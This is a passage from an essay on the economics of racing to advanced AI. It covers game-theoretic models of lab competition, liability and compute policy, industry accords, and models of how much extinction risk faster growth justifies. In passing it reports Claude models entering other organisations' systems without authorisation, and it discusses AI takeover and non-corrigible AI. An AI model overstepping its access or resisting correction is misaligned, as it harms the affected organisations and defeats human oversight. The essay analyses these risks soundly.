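The terms in the brackets are the two dangers that Gan separates, from having a system in use and from advancing to a stronger one. A slower lab has more safety knowledge by the time it reaches each level, but it also spends longer living with systems that are already dangerous. At the racing speed, an extra month of delay removes about 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard through added knowledge and adds 2.6 through longer exposure. After rounding, the value of a month is 8.3 points. (Cumulative hazard adds up the monthly hazard rates, so 8.3 points isn't the same as an 8.3-point fall in the probability of catastrophe.)

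Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the labs would accept another month of delay if it removed more than 0.25 percentage points of hazard, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab would accept the delay only if it removed more than 8.3 points. The lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, which raises the threshold to 0.75 points. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership, because a month's head start improves a lab's odds against each rival by about 8 percent and the winner's prize makes up half of the industry's value.

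Gan then removes the two causes separately. The 37 months in this table follow from his formula for arrival dates:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race but count all the hazard they add | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs race but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
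| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If the labs also spent 25 percent of their compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe under a common rule would be 4.1 percent.

How much of the extra risk comes from the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest before or after making labs count all the hazard they add. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes only the last 39 percent, and the average is 65 percent. There is no single correct split, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard also gives three times as much weight to every private reason for speed. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second, an average of 44 percent.

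The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for controlling when American developers reach given levels of capability. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and set the strength of the contest to match, which partly explains the contest's large role. The 69 months and the 5.8 percent are results of the model, but they require nearly halting capability research. If the common rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the lowest chance of catastrophe it could achieve would be 47 percent.

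The fit fails under some plausible assumptions. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs choose to spend half their compute on capability research. In a 9-month takeoff with the original strength of contest, they would spend the maximum of 95 percent. The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because labs would then spend more than half even without a contest, since they discount the future and leave out part of the hazard. The medians of 5 and 10 percent in the survey of AI researchers are below that limit, although Gan's figure should be higher than theirs because it assumes a full-speed takeoff happens.

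The case for delay depends even more on safety research. If researchers learned nothing in an extra year, waiting would only lengthen the period of danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Nobody has measured how quickly safety knowledge accumulates. Gan chose a rate at which a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, a judgment also taken from the AI Futures Project's example.

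Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds rivals' reactions to examine when governments could sustain a pause. Threatening to resume racing if a rival cheats works only if the government would be willing to do it. In the main scenario, a race from the start of the pause would carry an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. That danger gives both sides a strong reason to want a pause, but it also means the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. Its threat is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. As safety research makes a race more survivable, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. An agreement can then hold until month 10.4 at the baseline cost of monitoring.

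### When the catastrophe drops out of the comparison

Tan's model of early deployment leads to a bleaker conclusion. It draws on real options theory, which treats an irreversible investment as an option to act now or wait. Uncertainty usually makes waiting valuable, because a firm can learn more before it invests and avoid an expensive mistake. Waiting is worth less if a rival can take the whole prize first.

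Suppose AGI is worth V to the winner and nothing to the loser. It costs I to deploy, works safely with probability p, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. The two sides then expect

$$\text{Leader: } pV-(1-p)D-I \qquad\qquad \text{Follower: } -(1-p)D$$

The catastrophe term cancels, so deploying first is better whenever pV exceeds I, no matter how large D is. With p = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 500, a player deploys first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but the expected payoff is positive only if the prize is worth more than 137.5. If the prize is worth 50, the leader expects to lose 70 and still deploys, because a follower expects to lose 100. Doubling D raises the break-even prize to 262.5 and leaves the deployment threshold at 12.5. Tan calls the range of prize values between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

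The cancellation depends on what the follower gets. Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys at that moment with the same chance of success. If nobody deployed when one player held back, holding back would be worth zero, D would count in full, and a player would deploy only above 137.5. Tan also assumes that more time for research makes AGI safer, but compares the options at a single date, which leaves out what both sides could gain by waiting together. Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite, that greater danger ends the race sooner, because when one firm stops, its rival may stop too. Tan's result fits the last days of a race in which each side is sure the other is about to deploy, but it is much less convincing for years of development in which they can observe each other.

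If each side thinks its own system is safer, the risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out, and the pressure to deploy grows. In the same example, suppose a player thinks its rival's AGI would be safe with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8. The player now expects to lose 150 by following and at most 110 by leading, so it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. The more such a player fears catastrophe, the more it wants to be first. Several heads of AI companies have justified joining the race by saying that their company would be safer than its rivals.

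### How people behaved in an experimental race

All these models assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people choose between speed and safety. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each one to play a company developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

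In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Both could see the other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average length was nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied. A winner or joint winner could then suffer a setback and lose all their earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment.

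In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would each expect to earn 59 units. If both always chose unsafe development, they would each expect about 61 units when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 when it was 60 percent, and 7 when it was 90 percent. Even so, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in unsafe choices between the 60 and 90 percent treatments, the comparison they had registered in advance. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

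The rules may partly explain why players responded weakly to risk. Players faced the maximum risk only if they chose unsafe development in every round, but a single unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who always chose safe development. Over nine rounds, that one unsafe choice carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback in the harshest treatment, and it would have raised the player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

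Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. When players were level and had just chosen safe development, their odds of switching to unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. If both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect was only just significant when the analysis took account of each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and wasn't significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe behaviour, if anything. The evidence that players copy a rival is therefore stronger than the evidence for the claim in the paper's title.

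The experiment makes it more plausible that one lab's carelessness could spread to others, and that the people running labs might respond more to a rival's last move than to the size of the danger. It can't show how strong these effects would be in a company with a board, regulators and years to think. It also can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival. Each player's setback hurt only that player, so nobody had to decide whether to risk another player's earnings or everyone's.

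## What would slow the race?

A factory owner can buy fire insurance and has to pay for any damage to the neighbours, so it makes sense to install sprinklers. No comparable market protects human survival. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh pointed out that future people can't buy insurance, sue for damages or pay anyone today to protect them. Survival is also a global public good, so each country would rather others paid for it. Developers profit from more capable systems but earn little from safeguards that mostly protect other people.

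### Making developers pay

Courts can make developers pay for the harm they cause, but a firm can't lose more than it owns. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. AI companies are very valuable, but a catastrophe could cost far more than they are worth. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above 2 trillion dollars and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

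Suppose a lab worth 2 trillion dollars has a 1 percent chance of causing 100 trillion dollars of damage. The expected harm is 1 trillion dollars, but the lab expects to pay only 20 billion, because it can't pay more than it is worth. A safety measure that halved the danger would prevent 500 billion dollars of expected harm, but the lab would spend at most 10 billion on it, since that is all the lab would save. If the damage included human extinction, nobody would be left to sue or pay.

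Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes an accident that could easily have been much worse, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took. If the kind of failure behind a 100-trillion-dollar catastrophe also causes 100 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, damages of 1 trillion dollars per accident would cover the full expected harm, and the lab in the example could pay that once. If there are only 10 such accidents per catastrophe, the damages would be 10 trillion dollars per accident, which the lab couldn't pay.

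Courts would have to guess that ratio. The US Supreme Court also indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Huge penalties could also discourage companies from looking for or reporting near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes several recent incidents that companies themselves disclosed, including four in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

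Tan argues that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the danger is existential, because small and fatal accidents come from the same failures of alignment and a developer can't know in advance which kind it will cause. In Tan's model of early deployment, the shared loss drops out of each side's decision because it hits both sides whoever deploys, while a fine still matters because only the side that deploys pays it. In the earlier example, with a prize of 50 and a 20 percent chance of failure, each side would prefer to let the other go first if the fine were above 150, three times the prize. If half of all failures killed everyone, the fine would have to be 300, because it could be collected only after the other half.

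A law could also require developers to buy insurance before they train or deploy dangerous systems. Insurers have more money than most developers and a reason to inspect them. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and one failure could bring claims from all their customers at once. The US has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, but the act also caps their liability, so premiums don't reflect the largest losses.

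Liability can help even if it covers only part of the harm. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race under fewer conditions if they bear any of society's losses.

### Fewer firms, dearer chips and a public lab

Gan's model of three labs allows a rough comparison of several other policies:

| | Compute that racing labs spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
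| Four labs race | 95% | 81% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| One of three labs almost stops capability research | 35% | 57% |
| Every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety | 75% | 54% |
| A head start is half as decisive | 8% | 49% |
| A common rule limits every lab's research | 0.06% | 5.8% |

With fewer labs, each has fewer rivals to take the prize from and bears more of the danger it adds. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, but Gan's calibrated cases support the same conclusion when each lab is a separate source of danger. Consolidation could backfire if the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone, because Polborn found that competitors are then most reckless when there are two of them.

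Governments could also make computing power more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competitors that buy compute and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s:

$$p=BX_p^{\beta}\qquad\qquad s=AX_s^{\alpha}p^{-\theta}$$

The X terms are the compute spent on safety and on performance, and A and B measure productivity. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are s, so s = 4 means an 80 percent chance of safety. The exponent θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance improves. When competitors are identical, a higher price for compute makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

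Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance. If θ is 1.5, its odds of safety fall by 16 percent because the danger from better performance outweighs the gain from safety work, so making compute more expensive would help. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent, and making compute more expensive would do harm. OpenAI's experience suggests a high θ. The company says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that more expensive compute could still backfire in a race between only a few firms.

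Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough compute subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely. If one developer fears disaster more than the other, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one, since falling behind would tempt it to neglect safety further. These findings come from numerical solutions at selected parameter values, and the large-subsidy result requires that the winner gain nothing from finishing sooner.

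Paying for safety research won't necessarily end the race either. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as a firm racing at full speed.

A government could instead run its own cautious project. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can improve outcomes in some circumstances, and according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, it could also encourage private firms to be more careful. The danger is that the project adds another competitor.

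In the earlier example where two firms divide their resources between speed and safety, each puts 33 percent into speed, and that is also the chance of disaster. If a public lab joins them and puts 10 percent into speed, each private firm raises its share to 36 percent, and the chance of disaster barely falls, from 33.3 to 32.8 percent. If the public lab puts in 20 percent, the chance rises to 34 percent. But if the public lab replaces one of the private firms and puts in 10 percent, the chance falls to 19 percent. In this simple case, taking over an existing lab works much better than starting a new one.

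### Rules for everyone and restraint by one lab

A common rule works in Gan's model because no lab can gain a lead when all of them must go at the same pace. But any lab could gain a lead by secretly breaking the rule, so a voluntary promise wouldn't last. The rule also has to limit speed. If every lab must use 25 percent of its compute for safety but can do research as fast as it likes, the labs offset part of the benefit by speeding up. The chance of catastrophe is then 54 percent, compared with 4.1 percent if the rule also limits research.

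Gan notes that an agreement on the speed of research raises questions of competition law. An agreement to slow research or set safety standards is easier to defend than one on prices or output, but his model doesn't prove that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

Restraint by one lab is easier to arrange than a common rule but reduces risk much less. In Gan's model with three labs, when one lab slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals reduce their research from 50 percent of compute to only 35 percent, and risk falls by 27 percent as much as it would under a common rule. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals also slow only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps without winning. With four labs, the prize must be worth more than eight times what each lab keeps. Below these thresholds, rivals speed up.

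### Sharing findings and watching rivals

Labs could also remove the contest by publishing every capability finding immediately. They would then advance together, so no lab could use research to get ahead, and each would face the full danger its own research added. Gan finds that this slows labs to the same pace as a common rule. But if labs publish late or keep some work private, part of the contest returns. Foreign rivals and people who want to misuse the technology could also read the findings.

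Governments could instead help rivals monitor each other. Firms find it hard to stop when news about their rivals arrives slowly, but at intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can make stopping even harder. Monitoring can't replace trust either. In the earlier example with a 10 percent yearly hazard, disaster is certain if each firm thinks its rival is less than 31 percent likely to be rational. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, cutting the average delay in news from a year to zero lowers that threshold only to 26 percent. Tan finds that verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one side could break out and deploy, less stable.

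### Adopting the technology gradually

Governments can also limit where people use a dangerous technology. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model (*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, 2024), a new technology raises productivity across many sectors, but society doesn't know at first whether it will prove harmful. As time passes without a disaster, the technology looks safer. The best policy is therefore to adopt it gradually, usually speeding up over time.

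As a simplified example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would reveal itself at a rate of 20 percent a year. Using it is worth 1 unit a year in each sector. In a sector that would suffer 5 units of permanent damage, the expected damage is 0.5 units a year, so people should adopt the technology immediately. In a sector that would suffer 20 units, the expected damage is 2 units a year, so they should wait. After five and a half years without bad news, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 25 percent, and it becomes worthwhile to adopt it in the second sector too.

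Irreversibility makes waiting valuable. If the second sector could abandon the technology without harm three times out of four, its expected damage would fall to 0.5 units a year, and it too should adopt immediately. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

Firms adopt too quickly when they don't bear all of the damage. A uniform tax helps but is usually not enough. In the example, if firms bear none of the damage, a tax above 1 unit a year would keep the technology out of both sectors, and a lower tax would not keep it out of either. The remedy is to restrict use in the most dangerous sectors first. This works better for AI in power grids or weapons than for an AI that could escape from a laboratory and threaten everyone. It also works only if people can see signs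 of danger while they can still respond, and an extinction risk might give no sign before the extinction itself.

### What companies have agreed so far

The statements Hassabis and Amodei made at Davos could help if labs face a coordination problem, because they make each lab more confident that the other would follow if it slowed down. They would do little in a prisoner's dilemma.

In the White House accord, six companies agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and independent board committees. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", Basu reports. The accord has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Audits could make safety research more productive,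 but Gan finds that labs would lose 26 to 34 percent of that kind of gain by racing faster. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn little about each other.

OpenAI's pause in September showed restraint by one lab. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he warned AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. Eight days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the limits also restrict how far AI may surpass people. The limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved.

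This is closer to a common rule than anything in the accord. It also resembles the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh study, in which firms stay within what safety research can handle. But it has no means of enforcement. Pachocki also didn't say where the first limit should be or when it would start, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures over time, which could help rivals see whether it is keeping to a limit.

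Perplexity could still be a poor measure of capability. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, can make them more capable without making them better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity might therefore push labs towards reinforcement learning, where rivals' progress would be harder to see and restraint harder to sustain.

### Is there a race to slow?

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the United States and China aren't in a race, because AI knowledge leaks and there is no finish line. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. Anthropic has described campaigns by three Chinese companies to train models on Claude's answers, using more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson attribute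 lasting leads, such as the decades-long US lead in stealth aircraft, to factories and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy.

If a lead is worth less than companies think, they also lose less by slowing down. Gan finds that when a head start is half as decisive, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that less decisive races are usually safer. But labs still ignore most of the danger they add, so even with no contest at all, Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 12 percent, about twice the figure under a common rule. Labs and governments also act on what they believe a lead is worth, and many believe it is worth a great deal.

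The argument is weakest if AI begins to improve itself, because a small lead could then grow quickly. Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI would improve fast enough to make a lead last, since progress would still depend on chips and electricity. Pachocki's warning about 2027 makes their view less reassuring.

The opposite objection is that slowing down would give the lead to a less careful country. Whether this is a good argument depends on the numbers. Suppose an American lab has an 80 percent chance of finishing first and its Chinese rival has a 20 percent chance. The risk of disaster is 20 percent if the American lab wins and 40 percent if the rival does, so the overall risk is 24 percent. If slowing down halves the American lab's risk, it lowers the overall risk as long as the rival's chance of finishing first stays below about 47 percent, but raises it if that chance is higher.

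How much one side's restraint slows the race depends heavily on how rivals react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, restraint by one side could slow both. When the leader slows down, a rival that learns from its leaks also has less to copy. Restraint does much less to slow a rival that has its own chips and ideas and is determined to keep going.

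## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

If advanced AI would make everyone much richer, slowing the race would delay those gains, and a society that refused every risk would never get them. Even a government that could enforce a common rule would therefore have to decide how much danger to accept. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. He answers with two small models in his 2023 working paper.

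### When to switch the AI off

Suppose a government can run an AI for T years. Consumption grows at rate g while the AI runs, and the hazard of extinction is δ a year, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones has all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which survivors consume the same amount forever. Expected welfare is then proportional to

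$$e^{-\delta T}\,u(c_0e^{gT})$$

Population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best choice of T.

One more year of AI brings a probability δ of losing u(c), the whole value of being alive. It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g·u′(c)c. The government should stop when the two are equal:

$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}=\frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, which is about 6 in the United States today. The right side is the growth that the AI delivers per unit of risk. If growth g is 10 percent and the annual extinction risk δ is 1 percent, the ratio is 10, so the AI should run until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. If δ is 2 percent, the ratio is 5, which is already less than the value of a year of life, so the government should never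 start the AI. With 10 percent growth, the break-even risk is 1.67 percent a year, whatever the curvature of utility.

Curvature does decide how long the AI runs once it has started. With log utility (γ = 1), the value of a year of life is 6 + log c, if today's consumption counts as 1. Getting from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1, and an increase of 57 percent is enough. The last column of this table follows from the same formulas:

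| Curvature | Yearly risk | AI runs for | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction | Gain in expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 1% | 40 years | 55 | 33% | 12% |
| γ = 2 | 1% | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% | 1.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1% | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% | 0.7% |
| Any of these | 2% | Never | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction looks even stranger given that it raises expected welfare by only 12 percent. Log utility also implies, oddly, that making AI safer can increase the total risk the government accepts. If the yearly risk fell to 0.5 percent, the government would run the AI for 140 years, make people about a million times richer, and accept a 50 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the total risk it accepts never exceeds 5.4 percent, whatever the yearly risk.

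Jones points out that people at different incomes would choose differently. A single figure for "society" hides this conflict. By the same formula with γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, they would want the AI to run for over five years and would accept a 10 percent chance of extinction. Someone who consumes twice the average wouldn't start the AI even at a yearly risk of 1 percent.

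### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

In the second model, the government either adopts the AI permanently, with a one-time probability of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows at 10 percent a year. Jones looks for the highest one-time risk at which adopting the AI is still worthwhile.

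When γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which starts at 6 and can never exceed 7. Jones's effective discount rate is 2 percent, half from time preference (net of births) and half from mortality, so a life spent permanently at the ceiling would be worth 7/0.02, or 350. Life under ordinary growth is worth 25 less, or 325, because people are not yet rich. Growth at 10 percent makes them rich sooner and raises the value to about 341.7. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

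If AI causes a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite immediately, welfare reaches its maximum of 350, so the cutoff rises only to 7.1 percent. At γ = 3, the cutoff is 2.6 percent. People on the ordinary path were already going to get most of the welfare that consumption can provide, and a singularity only gets them there sooner.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
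|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

These cutoffs come from the working paper. Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of slides summarising the published article, keeps the 33 percent cutoff for log utility but gives 2 percent or less for γ of 2 or 3, so the 4.9 percent is probably higher than his final result. Tom Houlden (2024), *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, a summary written for effective altruists, describes a revised second model in which the government can discount later generations at a different rate from the one people apply to their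 own lives. This revision may explain the lower figure.

New medicines and inventions may raise the ceiling. Houlden relays an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that a person with unlimited money can live better today than a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 and the ordinary path left it at 7, the cutoff for a singularity at γ = 2 would be 19 percent instead of 7 percent. The low tolerance for risk therefore depends on AI producing more of what people already value, rather than new things that they would value much more.

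### The exception for longer lives

An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it halves mortality, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff rises from 4.9 to 29 percent. Nearly all of the increase comes from longer life, since the cutoff would still be 26 percent if AI halved mortality but left growth unchanged.

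Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but an extra year of life doesn't. Extinction risk and ordinary mortality are also in the same units, since both are chances of dying, so a person who faces a small risk from AI and a large one from cancer cares about the total. The slides give a cutoff of 25 percent extinction risk at γ = 3 when mortality halves, and the effect is much stronger when the future counts for more.

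This exception holds only if the longer lives depend on the dangerous AI. If ordinary medicine, or narrower and safer AI, would have halved mortality anyway, the dangerous AI adds only faster growth, and the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 29 percent to about 4 percent. Whether a society should take a large risk for the sake of medicine therefore depends more on whether it can get the cures another way than on how valuable they are.

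### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish several ways in which transformative AI could lead to extinction. They ask whether it arrives, whether it takes over the important decisions, whether its goals are misaligned with human welfare at that point, and, if they are aligned, whether the AI is non-corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct its goals when circumstances change. With probabilities p₁ to p₄ for these four events, the chance of doom is

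$$p_1p_2p_3+p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

If the probabilities were 80, 50, 20 and 10 percent, for example, the chance of doom would be about 11 percent. The second term matters because an AI that starts out well aligned can still kill everyone later. Its designers might have left fresh water or breathable air out of its goals, which would have no effect until a new technology made it possible to do without them. Side effects of growth might build up unnoticed. The AI might also stop working after people had come to depend on it for survival.

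Growiec and Prettner then compare a world without a takeover, growing at 1.75 percent a year, with one in which AI takes over and growth reaches 5 to 40 percent. They think a growth explosion requires a takeover, since slow human decisions would otherwise limit growth. At 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45 percent with log utility and about 1 in 87,000 with γ = 2.

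That second figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's, although both models use the same γ. The difference comes from how much a year of life is worth in each model. Jones sets this value to match what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people initially consume about 47,000 times that amount. At γ = 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. For someone who consumes 40,000 dollars a year, that is nearly 2 billion dollars per year of life. With Jones's value of 6 in the same formulas, the acceptable risk would be about 8 percent.

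The same adjustment changes another of their results. At γ = 2, they find that a society should accept fast growth followed by certain extinction only if extinction comes at least 379 years after the takeover. If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption, that minimum would be about 85 years. We can learn little about AI from either figure, because a 3 percent discount rate gives very little weight to welfare that far in the future.

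One result in the March 2025 version can't be right. It reports that at γ = 2 a society should accept a 30 percent risk of immediate extinction followed by a second 30 percent risk, if the second comes at least 1,785 years later. But a society that rejects any immediate risk above 1 in 87,000 would reject the first of these, however late the second came.

Their comparison also leaves out the branch of their tree where AI never takes over. Such AI could still raise growth somewhat, with no risk of extinction from a takeover. If people could have 5 percent growth while staying in charge, they would have less reason to gamble on 30 percent. The case for caution is therefore stronger than the comparison with 1.75 percent suggests, even though the 1-in-87,000 figure is far too strict.

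### What people alive today would choose

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts only people who already exist and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence stopped ageing and kept everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching it now would raise their life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

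That number depends heavily on its assumptions. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33 percent. With the full 1,400 years, the cutoff would be 44 percent if people discounted their own future years at 3 percent, because most of the extra life is centuries away.

Bostrom's more useful model lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying now, 1 in 40, and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. Suppose research reduces the risk of a launch at a continuous rate k. People should wait as long as the yearly fall in that risk is worth more than the years they lose by dying before the launch. Without discounting, his assumptions imply that they should launch when the risk falls to

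$$P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k}$$

If research cuts the risk by 10 percent of its level each year, people should launch superintelligence once the risk falls to 19 percent. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent. Both delays match those in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If research cuts the risk by half each year, people should wait until it falls to 3.4 percent. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent of its level each year, they should launch at 69 percent, since most of them would die before the risk fell much further.

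Under the same formula, people with different life expectancies would disagree about when to launch. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, someone who expects to live another ten years would launch at a 48 percent risk, while someone with sixty years left would wait until the risk fell to 13 percent. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best launch date earlier.

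Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now with a 50 percent risk. Research cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, then 25 percent for a year, and then 5 percent. The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years. He advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before deploying it. In a race, though, a lead is worth most at that point, and each side has most to fear from a rival that deploys first. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including secret development and a build-up of chips that makes progress more sudden when the pause ends.

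As in Jones's exception, the result depends heavily on whether longer life requires superintelligence. If ordinary medicine halved today's mortality, the 19 percent threshold would fall to 10 percent. The larger limitation is that Bostrom's calculation ignores future generations and counts only the roughly 40 years of life that each living person would lose to extinction. He sets aside the question of what date would be best for humanity as a whole, and he warns readers not to fixate on his numbers.

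### Growth without AI, and the value of waiting

Jones's first model assumes that consumption stops growing when the AI is off, while Houlden allows it to keep growing at 2 percent. This weakens the case for running the AI, because extinction now destroys future growth as well and the AI's benefit is only the growth it adds. In the near-log case, with 10 percent growth from AI and a 1 percent yearly extinction risk, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk falls from 31 percent to 14. At γ = 2, the AI that Jones would run for 4.5 years is not worth starting at discount rates of 2 or 4 percent.

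Houlden also considers a pause that makes the AI safer. In his cases, waiting six months raises the value of the future by as much as 3.27 percent when utility is close to log. Otherwise it usually lowers that value slightly because it delays growth. He originally concluded that longer pauses were worthwhile only in narrow circumstances. In August 2025 he added a correction explaining that his code had returned pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones, but not the best overall. New code found worthwhile pauses that the original table had missed. He didn't update the table, so its zeros are not good evidence against pausing.

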